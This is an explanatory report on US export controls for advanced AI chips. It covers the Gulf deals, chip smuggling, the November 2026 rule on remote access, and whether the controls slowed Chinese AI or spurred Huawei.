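A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can often use one in another country. Until November 2026, the United States let non-Chinese buyers in most countries order any number of its newest chips and did little to restrict who used them afterward. An earlier plan to cap the computing power of most countries never took effect. The Gulf states have had their own agreements with the United States.

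### Why partner countries get the newest chips

From May 2025, BIS enforced its license requirement for the best AI chips only for certain groups of countries and for companies with a headquarters or parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration*, 2026). So a Malaysian company could order 100,000 Blackwell chips without a US license.

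Supporters of selling freely to partners argue that most of these chips add to the computing power of American and friendly companies. American cloud companies also want foreign sites, and EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) reports that cheap energy and available land attract them to the Gulf. Officials see the sales as a way to gain American influence too. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes that deal as securing America's place as the leading power in "SI", or super intelligence, the administration's term for AI.

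But a partner's chips can still help China. Smugglers can take them there, or Chinese companies can use them remotely.

Access to chips abroad also depends on the host country's safety and goodwill. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, strikes damaged two of Amazon's data center zones in the United Arab Emirates. EnterpriseAM reports that in September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of those zones. An American company that puts a large share of its chips in such a country could lose them in a crisis, when the US government most wants the computing power.

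### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration responded to these risks by limiting how much computing power each country could import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three groups.

| Destination | Limit |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 close partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No cap |
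| Most other countries, such as India, Poland and the UAE | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027 |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Refusal expected |

Dividing 790 million by the H200's TPP of 15,832 gives about 50,000 chips. BIS would normally have approved licenses up to that total and refused them beyond it.

Small orders did not require a license or count toward the country's cap. A customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way, or about 1,700 H200s. Large companies could get more by meeting security standards. An approved American or allied cloud company could place up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one country in the middle group. Other approved companies could buy the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s by 2027.

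According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, even among the closest partners, some buyers had to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside that group, including by renting them out. If the planned shipments exceeded 253 million TPP, equivalent to about 16,000 H200s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment left.

This was the fullest attempt so far to control number and performance together. The caps were set in TPP, so a country could not get around them by buying fewer, better chips. But as chips improved, a fixed cap would have allowed fewer of the newest ones each year. A cap that allowed 50,000 H200s would allow only 4,000 to 5,600 Rubins, so BIS would have had to keep raising it or accept that most countries would fall behind.

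The rule was never enforced because a new administration took office five days after it was published. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it and until January 2026 for the rest, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes protests from industry and allied governments. Countries such as Poland and Switzerland were in the middle group, whose computing power was capped, despite their close ties to the United States.

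BIS promised a replacement for the Diffusion Rule but took 18 months to produce one. It formally repealed the rule only in November 2026. In the meantime, the administration negotiated with individual governments.

### The Gulf agreements

The US government had blocked large chip sales to the Gulf because it feared the chips would reach China. President Trump reversed this policy in May 2025. That month, Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement could let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, and Nvidia announced that the Saudi company Humain would use several hundred thousand over five years.

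The first licenses were much smaller. In 2025 the United States allowed Saudi Arabia and the UAE up to 35,000 chips each, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined for AI* (2026). For the UAE, that was 7% of the annual number Reuters had reported.

In July 2026, BIS let UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, buy advanced AI chips without a license. It did the same for two Emirati AI companies, G42 and its cloud business Core42, and for eight American companies operating in the UAE: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The rule removed the limit on how many chips these buyers can get. BIS justified the change partly by citing the UAE's help in the war with Iran and its work on export controls. BIS also keeps an enforcement officer in the country.

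The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, and they must apply to renew it unless they have become "U.S. companies" by then. BIS did not define the phrase, which could mean anything from registering in an American state to selling a majority stake to an American owner. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) found that export control specialists had never seen such a condition and did not know how seriously to take it. June Park, a political economist quoted in the article, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the approval without restructuring the companies.

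Qatar got its own agreement on November 23, 2026. The Commerce Department will authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Of these, 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate and 100,000 for QAI, Qatar's national AI company. The conditions cover physical security, remote access and customer screening, and BIS is to monitor compliance.

A week later, Nvidia announced that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 Blackwell and Rubin chips in Israel by 2030. This number is a company's plan, whereas the figures for the Gulf are limits on what the US government will approve.

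| Country | Chips | H200-equivalents by TPP, if all were B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, 2025 approval | up to 35,000 | 130,000 |
| UAE, 2025 approval | up to 35,000 | 130,000 |
| UAE, July 2026 | no number for approved buyers | – |
| Qatar, through 2028 | up to 300,000 | 1.1 million |
| Israel, by 2030 (Nvidia's plan) | more than 200,000 | 760,000 |

The last column is only illustrative because the buyers will use several kinds of chip. If Qatar bought only Rubins, its 300,000 chips would equal between 2.7 million and 3.8 million H200s, several times the 880,000 chips that BIS approved for China by May. If QAI's 100,000 chips were B300s, they alone would have more than seven times the TPP that the Diffusion Rule allowed all of Qatar before any special approvals.

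### How many chips reach China illegally

Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. The range is wide because analysts cannot count smuggled chips directly. They look at reported cases and at trade data, especially where a country imports more chips than its known data centers seem to need, and then adjust for undiscovered cases, largely by judgment.

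Trade data can also mislead analysts about smuggling. As demand in China fell after the controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. The National Law Review (2026) suggests that some of the chips went on to China, but notes that companies had little reason to smuggle them if they could rent out the same computing power while apparently complying with the law. Treating every surplus chip in Malaysia as smuggled would therefore overestimate diversion.

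Some of the newest chips do get through. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, B300s recently turned up in a data center used by state-owned China Telecom.

Enforcement has affected only a small part of this trade. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced a case against a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $37,500 each, that is about 4,300 chips, or less than 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000.

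The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Each billion would buy about 27,000 H200s. US authorities began investigating in 2024 on suspicion that Megaspeed had smuggled some of its chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback on planned* (2026). The company denies wrongdoing.

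The case has also raised questions about how the Commerce Department treats Nvidia. The Straits Times reported on the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of December testimony by Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel. According to the summary, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler gave Teter permission to talk to the officials investigating Megaspeed, and they told him that sharing information about an open case would be "highly unusual." More than two years after the investigation began, it is still unclear how many of Megaspeed's chips, if any, went to China.

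### What triggers a license under the November 2026 rule

By the fall of 2026, rented chips made up about a fifth of the computing power available to China. Chinese companies needed a license to own advanced chips in Southeast Asia, but a local company could buy the same chips and rent them out.

The new rule, which took effect on November 19, requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center outside the United States if the seller knows that the center gives companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. For the H200, the calculation is:

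12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

It takes 758 H200s to exceed the threshold, or a smaller number of newer chips. That many H200s can run thousands of copies of a strong model but are far too few to train a leading one.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000–60,000 | 201–223 |
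| Rubin | 140,000–200,000 | 61–86 |

The National Law Review calculated most of these numbers, using the lower TPP for the B300. The Rubin figures come from the same division. Nvidia sells Rubins in racks of 72, so renting one or two racks to a Chinese company is enough to require a license. As with the Diffusion Rule's caps, the threshold will allow fewer chips of each new generation unless BIS raises it.

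Only the computing power that the restricted companies can use counts toward the limit, so a center with 100,000 H200s can rent 700 of them to Alibaba without a license. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule does not settle whether an operator must add separate customers together. For example, 20 Chinese customers with 50 H200s each would have 1,000 chips in total, or 15.8 million TPP, but none would be close to the limit alone.

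BIS reviews these applications case by case. A Chinese company buying a B300 still faces a presumption of denial, so the official standard is now looser for renting the best chips than for buying them. The amount of rented computing power China loses will depend on how many licenses BIS grants.

### Linked data centers and hidden customers

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share work and operate as a single system. If an operator runs two sites together for a Chinese customer and each has 400 H200s, BIS counts them as one site with 800.

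The rule does not appear to cap the total number of chips one customer can rent from unrelated operators. A Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of 100 operators, for a total of 70,000. Chips spread across many operators are much less useful for training than for inference, so the rule is likely to limit training more than inference.

A chip supplier must find out who a data center's customers are by obtaining the data center's own checks on them, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data center cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

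The checks also cover the customers of a data center's customers. Suppose a European company rents 1,000 H200s and uses them to train a model for Baidu. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data* (2026) explains that this arrangement needs a license even though the data center has no Chinese customer. Supplying a finished model to a Chinese company can also require a license, which could affect many ordinary AI businesses if BIS applies the rule broadly.

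If a data center operator legally buys chips for local customers and later rents more than 12 million TPP of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a license. The operator is responsible even if it took no part in the original import. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026) notes that American companies get no exemption for their foreign data centers.

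This also applies to the approved buyers in the UAE. Their approval waives the license requirement based on destination, but not the controls on how they use the chips. G42 can buy Blackwells without a license, but it needs one to rent more than a few hundred of them to ByteDance.

Data centers inside the United States are a large gap. The National Law Review points out that chips there have never left the country, so the rule does not cover Chinese companies that rent them. An American operator can therefore rent chips to these companies at home without the license it would need in Malaysia. Congress would probably have to act to close this gap, because BIS's powers concern exports.

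### The exception for recommendation systems

A data center does not need the new license if it provides restricted companies with computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that chooses which products a shop displays or which videos an app plays next. The system may rank, filter or suggest content but must not generate any. The supplier must also report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer and the amount of computing power.

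The exception spares a profitable business that adds little to China's frontier AI. It will be hard to police, though, because the same chips can rank videos or train a language model, and BIS would have to rely largely on the operator to notice a switch. Katten also found that the rule itself exempts these systems, but BIS's introduction to it suggests that existing ones may continue for only 90 days before they need a license.

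### Five more countries

The rule adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher risk of diversion. The requirement applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips. BIS will judge each application on its merits, considering how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with the United States.

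Buyers with a headquarters or parent company in the United States are exempt if the seller sends BIS a monthly report on what it shipped and to whom. Microsoft can therefore keep equipping a data center in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a license. This gives BIS more control over where the chips go, but also gives American cloud companies an advantage in five large markets.

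BIS can add other countries to the list. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or a lower standing under the export rules.

The rule also addresses chips that Chinese companies design and have foreign factories make, as Huawei did with TSMC. Factories will now need a license to deliver certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer meets its conditions. Holland & Knight warns that the requirement will immediately disrupt some companies in friendly countries, notably Israel, whose designers cannot qualify without individual approval.

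### The 90-day transition

Data centers that already provide "significant" computing power to restricted companies must obtain a license, not just apply for one, by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. An operator that continues without a license may "face future export restrictions", which could mean it can no longer buy American chips.

BIS did not define "significant", although it seems to have had the 12 million TPP threshold in mind. An operator has only three months, including the winter holidays, to identify its customers' owners, measure how much computing power each group uses, and get a decision from BIS. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect had 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

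### Was renting already illegal?

BIS says some of this renting had been illegal since 2023. A rule from that year requires a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. In its introduction to the November rule, BIS states that this requirement always covered chips bought on a Chinese company's behalf and chips in a data center where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. BIS advises anyone who violated the requirement to report themselves.

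This older control uses a different threshold from the new one. A center with 600 H200s that rents all of them to Tencent is below the new threshold of 12 million TPP but above the older one of 50%. A center with 100,000 H200s that rents 10,000 to Tencent is far above the new threshold but below the older one, because Tencent uses only 10% of the chips.

Many companies had read the 2023 rule more narrowly, with good reason. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised for years that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power. WilmerHale adds that BIS supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over cloud computing, which suggests that BIS doubted it already had it. Congress has not passed the bill. In May 2026 BIS also told legitimate data center operators that they did not have to stop using their chips because of its guidance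 on Chinese companies abroad.

Even supporters of the new rule have described it as closing a gap in the law, which implies that renting was not clearly illegal before. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) quotes its chairman, John Moolenaar, praising BIS for closing "dangerous export control loopholes China has been exploiting for years".

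BIS's position is still reasonable in some cases. If a company in Singapore bought 10,000 chips only because ByteDance had agreed to rent them all, BIS can fairly call that an export for ByteDance, whoever owned the hardware. The argument is much weaker when an operator bought chips for general use and found a large Chinese customer a year later. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and a court may have to decide. Until then, operators must either admit to something that may not have been an offense or stay silent and risk a penalty.

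### First effects on contracts

The first change came in November, shortly before BIS announced the rule, when Nvidia told data center operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. This closely matches BIS's 50% test, so Nvidia may have been protecting itself against the older control. An operator can meet Nvidia's requirement and still violate the new rule. For example, an operator that has 10,000 H200s and rents 4,900 of them to Chinese companies is at more than six times the new rule's threshold.

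The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that data center operators may not have the right under existing contracts to ask what their customers do with the chips or whom those customers serve. Katten, another law firm, recommends clauses that ban use or resale by restricted companies and let the operator inspect, suspend or end the service. It also advises lenders to check a data center's customers before financing it, because a project that depends on one large Chinese tenant could lose most of its income if BIS refuses a license.

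## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI or sped up China's own chip industry?

The controls have probably done both. Chinese developers say a shortage of chips is delaying their models, and the shortage has pushed them to write software for Huawei's chips and to design chips of their own. Nobody can measure how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI. Selling China more American chips would probably not hold Huawei back, because factory capacity and memory limit its output more than demand does.

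### What Chinese developers say

DeepSeek described one effect of the shortage in its paper *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), writing that its model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had used less compute in training. It planned to fix this with a larger run of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. The paper lists two other weaknesses, long-winded answers and poorer results on complex tasks, but does not attribute them to a lack of compute. According to CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and China's premier, Li Qiang, have both publicly called the chip controls the country's biggest constraint in AI.

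By 2026 the shortage also affected inference. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April, it warned that it could handle only a limited amount of work until Huawei shipped its Ascend 950PR systems at scale in the second half of the year, the South China Morning Post reported.

Tencent and Alibaba discussed the shortage with investors in November 2026, just after the United States restricted rented chips. The table combines the accounts in Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, and in a report by the Hong Kong news site HK01.

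| | Tencent | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The next model will take longer | Too early to know the effect on its Qwen models |
| Inference | Chinese chips should be enough | Already serves models on Chinese chips |
| Cloud business | No substantial loss of revenue | Growth may slow to 30–45%, then return to 50% or more by 2028 |
| Chinese chip supply | The controls will speed it up | Its own chips will reach mass production in 2027 and 2028 |

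Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that computing power in China could be scarcest in 2027 and 2028, and that the company might lower its target of 20 gigawatts of data-center capacity.

Tencent arranged in October to rent 100,000 chips from the American company Oracle, but Oracle withdrew in November, according to ServerNews' *Tencent*. If those chips were as good as H200s, Tencent could have used them to repeat Grok 4's training run within five months.

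Executives have reasons to distort what they say about chips. A developer can blame a chip shortage for a weak model, and a company that sells cloud services wants investors to believe it has enough chips. In August 2025, Tencent said it had enough chips to train models for several years. Alibaba also plans to list its chip division, T-Head, on the stock market, so it benefits from praising T-Head's products. The admissions that training will slow and that cloud growth may fall are more credible because they were bad news for the companies' shareholders.

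The controls may hurt smaller developers more than large ones. The Business Times' *Alibaba’s AI ambitions face steep challenge in US chip controls* reports that analysts at the bank Nomura expect independent AI companies, with the possible exception of DeepSeek, to have more trouble getting chips for training than Alibaba and ByteDance, which have more money and already own many chips.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

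The best Chinese models trail the best American ones, as we would expect if the controls slow Chinese AI, but estimates of the gap vary. Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines results from many tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and DeepSeek evaluated the same model in its paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

Other estimates give the gap as a percentage. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap* gives a figure from Stanford University's AI Index, based on the Arena leaderboard, where people choose between two models' answers. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, gives a later estimate.

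| Estimate | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek, on its own V4 | 2026 | 3–6 months |
| Stanford, in CIW | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | June 2026 | 6% |
| China Daily | October 2026 | about 3% |

The percentages are a poor measure of how far apart the models are. On Arena, the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. The zero point of such ratings is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to both scores would shrink the percentage without changing the models. Only the 39-point difference matters, and by the formula used for chess ratings, it means that people preferred the American model about 56% of the time.

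A gap in months is easier to interpret, but scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it depends on when companies release their models. Suppose the best American model scores 140 in January, a new one scores 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind if compared with the January model and two months behind if compared with the July one. A line drawn through the American scores reaches 145 in April, which gives a gap of five months.

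Analysts also disagree about how the gap is changing. CAISI found that it was widening, while The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis that shows it staying about the same. Bloomberg Intelligence found that it was narrowing, from an average of 10–15% over the previous year.

The choice of tests probably explains much of this. CAISI's suite included cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, two of DeepSeek V4's weakest areas. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites and apps. But it was far behind in the British and American governments' hacking tests that month. Chinese models are probably about half a year behind overall, with no clear trend in the gap.

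That gap alone cannot show what effect the controls have had. Epoch AI's average begins in 2023, after the first controls on AI chips, so it includes no earlier period for comparison. A steady lag of seven months could mean that the controls had no effect, or that they stopped China from catching up.

The lag is more informative when compared with computing power. The compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so today's leading runs use about 2.6 times as much as those of seven months ago. The United States has perhaps five to twelve times as much AI computing power as China. Chinese developers therefore seem to be closer to the leaders than their share of the world's chips would suggest, perhaps because they use their chips more efficiently, copy from the leaders or concentrate on fewer projects.

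### Which chips trained the leading Chinese models?

DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia H800s, and the South China Morning Post reported in 2026 that the leading Chinese models still relied on advanced American chips for training. If that is true, tighter controls could slow the next models.

DeepSeek has not disclosed what it used for V4, according to Gizchina. The V4 paper reports that the company tested one technique, which hides the delay of moving data between chips, on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. This tells outsiders little about the main training run. The paper does give enough detail to estimate the run's size. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each weight the model uses on each token of training text. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

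6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25 operations

That is about three times V3's total. A little over 3,000 H200s could do that much computation in 90 days with 16-bit arithmetic, and any large Chinese technology company could get that many. The shortage therefore didn't prevent a run of V4's size, but it may explain why DeepSeek didn't attempt a much larger one. The largest American run of 2026 was probably about 130 times bigger than V4's. The shortage probably also limited DeepSeek's experiments before the run and the number of customers it could serve afterward.

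Some training now runs on Chinese chips as well. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training of the V4 models on a large Huawei Ascend system. Post-training adapts a finished base model to particular tasks and usually takes much less compute than building it.

Alibaba has gone further. TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) reports Wu saying that the next Qwen is training on T-Head chips. According to Ganglani, Wu also said these chips could already support training "ultra-large-scale" models. T-Head had shipped more than 560,000 chips by May 2026, according to The Standard's *Alibaba unveils new AI chip in push for domestic alternatives*, though The Business Times notes that they trail Nvidia's best in performance.

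If that Qwen model comes close to the American leaders, it will be good evidence that China can train strong models without Nvidia. The controls could still have held Alibaba back, because it might have finished a better model sooner with American chips.

### Why nobody can isolate the effect

The effect of the controls is hard to measure. There is no identical country with unrestricted access to chips to compare China with, and the controls have never cut Chinese developers off from American chips. Developers stockpiled chips before each new restriction and rented others abroad. Smugglers brought in more. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth reached China through Malaysia, enough to buy about 80,000 H200s at normal prices. Models released before 2027 therefore show the effect of a partial shortage, and the rule on rented chips may have a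 larger effect on later models.

Efficient methods also make the effect of the controls harder to measure. When processing a million tokens of text, DeepSeek's V4 Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for its record of the text. DeepSeek might have worked less hard on such savings if it had owned more chips. If so, the controls improved its software but worsened its hardware, and only the combined result is visible. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so American developers can use them too.

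Distillation makes the gap look even smaller, because a Chinese developer that trains its model on an American model's answers will seem less affected by the chip shortage than it is. The developer would also depend on American companies continuing to produce better models to copy.

The effect on chipmaking is easier to see. In 2019, Huawei designed an AI chip that was, on paper, the most powerful in the world, and TSMC made it. The United States then cut Huawei off from TSMC. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire of CFR says Huawei's next AI chip did not appear until 2024 and was substantially worse than rival chips. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* attributes much of China's weakness to limits on chipmaking equipment. It notes that China reportedly legally imported about a million weakened Nvidia chips in 2024, five times the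 number the US Commerce Secretary expected Huawei to make in 2025.

### The case for selling

Nvidia and officials in the Trump administration argue that refusing to sell chips to China helps Huawei. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*, which opposes the sales, summarizes their argument that money a Chinese company spends on an Nvidia H200 is money Huawei can't use to develop better chips, and that sales keep Chinese AI running on American hardware.

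Software makes this second effect stronger. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools that Nvidia has improved for almost 20 years. Moving CUDA code to another company's chips takes a lot of work, so developers who start with Nvidia tend to stay. If Nvidia leaves the market, developers have to use Huawei's tools, report bugs and write missing parts, which makes Huawei's chips easier for the next customer to use.

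Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) and ITIF (2025), a Washington technology policy think tank, both make this argument. Tech Policy Press says this has already happened, with companies that once preferred American chips now designing products for Chinese ones, partly because they cannot plan billion-dollar projects around a supply that Washington may cut off.

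ITIF still supports controls on chipmaking equipment, which it considers a far more effective way to slow China. Most supporters of chip controls also want equipment controls, so the dispute is mainly about finished chips.

### The reply: Huawei already sells what it can make

Opponents of the sales answer that Huawei already has enough customers. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, cites a Chinese analysis that identifies production capacity as the main bottleneck for Huawei's chips. If Alibaba buys H200s instead of Ascends, another Chinese company will buy the Ascends, so Huawei will earn about the same and China will have more computing power in total.

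They also doubt that dependence would last. In CFR's collection of expert views, Zongyuan Zoe Liu argues that Beijing buys foreign technology to learn from it and intends to do without it later. A company that buys H200s can also keep using them for years if the United States stops selling more, so a cutoff would limit its future growth but not reduce its current computing power.

McGuire adds that if officials let companies sell only chips slightly better than China's best, those companies gain by exaggerating how good Chinese chips are. He was responding to Jensen Huang's remark that China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States in chipmaking. McGuire is right that the specifications of Huawei's planned chips were years behind Nvidia's, but DeepSeek's later results showed that good software can make up part of the difference in inference.

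### China wanted its own chips before 2022

China's policy of self-sufficiency predates the chip controls. The government set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014 and published an industrial plan, Made in China 2025, the following year. The plan's target was for China to supply 70% of its own core components and materials by 2025.

The controls probably affected private companies more than the government. Before 2022, Alibaba and Tencent could buy Nvidia's best chips and had little commercial reason to accept worse ones, whatever officials wanted. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that restrictions, starting with the action against Huawei in 2019, provoked a national effort to do without Western chip technology. In CSIS's earlier report, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, describes a network of more than 2,000 companies that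 aims for over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. The old target for 2025 was similar, which suggests that a strong motive was not enough to meet it on time.

### China has turned American chips away

China's treatment of American chips is the best evidence against the idea that selling it chips would keep it dependent on them. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, China's internet regulator told companies not to buy the chip, citing security. CFR argued in December 2025 that this was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get something better.

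That explanation became less convincing the next year, when Washington offered the much better H200 and Beijing still held back most of the approved chips. Beijing might have been holding out for Blackwells, but its preference for Chinese chips in inference looks more like an effort to protect its own industry. Nvidia can take little business from Huawei if Beijing decides where Nvidia can compete.

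Chinese companies placed $35 billion of orders for Nvidia's weaker graphics cards in 2026. Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue that year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, from the partisan newsletter Dossier. If both figures are right, Nvidia could still compete for a large part of the market, even as Huawei grew quickly.

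### More money does not quickly make more chips

Huawei cannot easily turn extra revenue into extra chips within a year, which weakens the argument for selling chips to China. CFR says the controls on chipmaking equipment have kept SMIC at the older "7-nanometer" process, which Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. Huawei's phones need the same scarce capacity, and ChinaTalk estimates that they use more than 50 million processors a year. The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also limits how many AI chips Huawei can make.

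Over several years, however, China can use money to build factories and develop equipment. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *陸國產算力帶動 德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%* reports forecasts by two American banks. JPMorgan expects Chinese chips to meet about 80% of the country's demand for AI hardware by 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Goldman Sachs expects Chinese suppliers' share of the country's chipmaking equipment market to rise from 26% to 38% over the same period, so China would still buy most of its equipment from abroad. Goldman also warns that Huawei's ability to mass-produce its own HBM is unproven.

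These forecasts fit the views of Alibaba and Tencent, which both see a shortage now and expect much more domestic supply in 2027 or 2028. Executives who plan to sell cloud services on those chips have an incentive to be optimistic, but Alibaba is also basing its own training plans on them. Wu told investors that the company would do most of its training on T-Head chips in both years.

### DeepSeek moves to Huawei

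Alongside its December 2026 results from the Ascend 950, DeepSeek published the software that runs its V4.1 Flash model on the chip. In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, DeepSeek says its own service has shown that Chinese chips can run AI models to the highest standards.

The release supports the argument about software. TecnoAndroid reports that DeepSeek's engineers raised the Ascend's output from 2,469 tokens a second to about 6,800, partly by spreading the model over 64 chips instead of 32. Other Chinese companies can now use that work for free. DeepSeek also writes much of its code in TileLang, a programming language that works on different makers' chips, which reduces reliance on CUDA. DeepSeek would have had less reason to do this if it could have bought as many Blackwells as it wanted.

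But Zaobao notes that the published software supports Nvidia's chips as well as Huawei's. DeepSeek has made it easier to use either company's chips, so it could switch back to Nvidia for some work if Nvidia offered a better price.

The results also cover only inference. According to UDN, Deutsche Bank estimated that DeepSeek could earn a gross margin of about 80% running V4.1 Flash on the Ascend, though DeepSeek may pay Huawei less for chips than other companies do. The bank still thought that large pretraining runs needed foreign chips. Chinese chips have therefore become a real alternative for running models, but they are still unproven for training the largest ones.

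### How the effect depends on the number and quality of chips sold

American chips threaten Huawei's sales most when they are about as good as Huawei's and available in large numbers. An H20 can do much of the same work as an Ascend 950, so a Chinese cloud company could buy either for inference. Chips that are far better than Huawei's help Chinese AI more, especially in training, where Huawei's chips are less competitive.

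| What the United States sells | Likely effect on Chinese AI | Likely effect on Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| A few chips similar to Huawei's | Small | Small |
| Many chips similar to Huawei's | More inference, little extra training | Strongest competition for its current business |
| A few chips much better than Huawei's | Helps training if one developer gets most of them | Small |
| Many chips much better than Huawei's | Large gains in training and inference | Small during a shortage, larger once supply catches up |

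The case for selling is therefore strongest for chips like the H20 and weakest for a large sale of H200s or Blackwells during a shortage. Such a sale would give China the most computing power while taking few orders from Huawei.

The effect of US chip sales on Chinese chipmakers also depends on timing. On JPMorgan's figures, Chinese chips met 40% of China's demand in 2025, leaving 60% open to imports. The United States could therefore have sold China one and a half times as much computing power as Chinese companies made before taking customers from them. If Chinese chips meet 80% of demand in 2028, the United States could sell only a quarter as much as Chinese companies make before doing so. Large sales would then compete directly with Huawei, but Beijing would also have less reason to let the chips in.

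## How should limits on performance and quantity be set?

The main proposals differ in whether they measure chip exports against a fixed performance level, the newest American chip, the best Chinese chip, American sales of the same product, or the two countries' total computing power.

| Rule | Aim | Main advocates | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every chip above a fixed performance level | Keep the largest possible lead | The Biden administration; Representative Gregory Meeks | Ignores how many weaker chips China buys |
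| Sell chips about 18 months behind the newest | Earn revenue while Americans keep better hardware | Trump administration officials | Exported performance rises with American progress |
| Match the best chip China makes in volume | Compete with Huawei without giving China much better chips | Representative John Moolenaar; Phillips-Robins and Tan | Officials must judge which Chinese chip is best |
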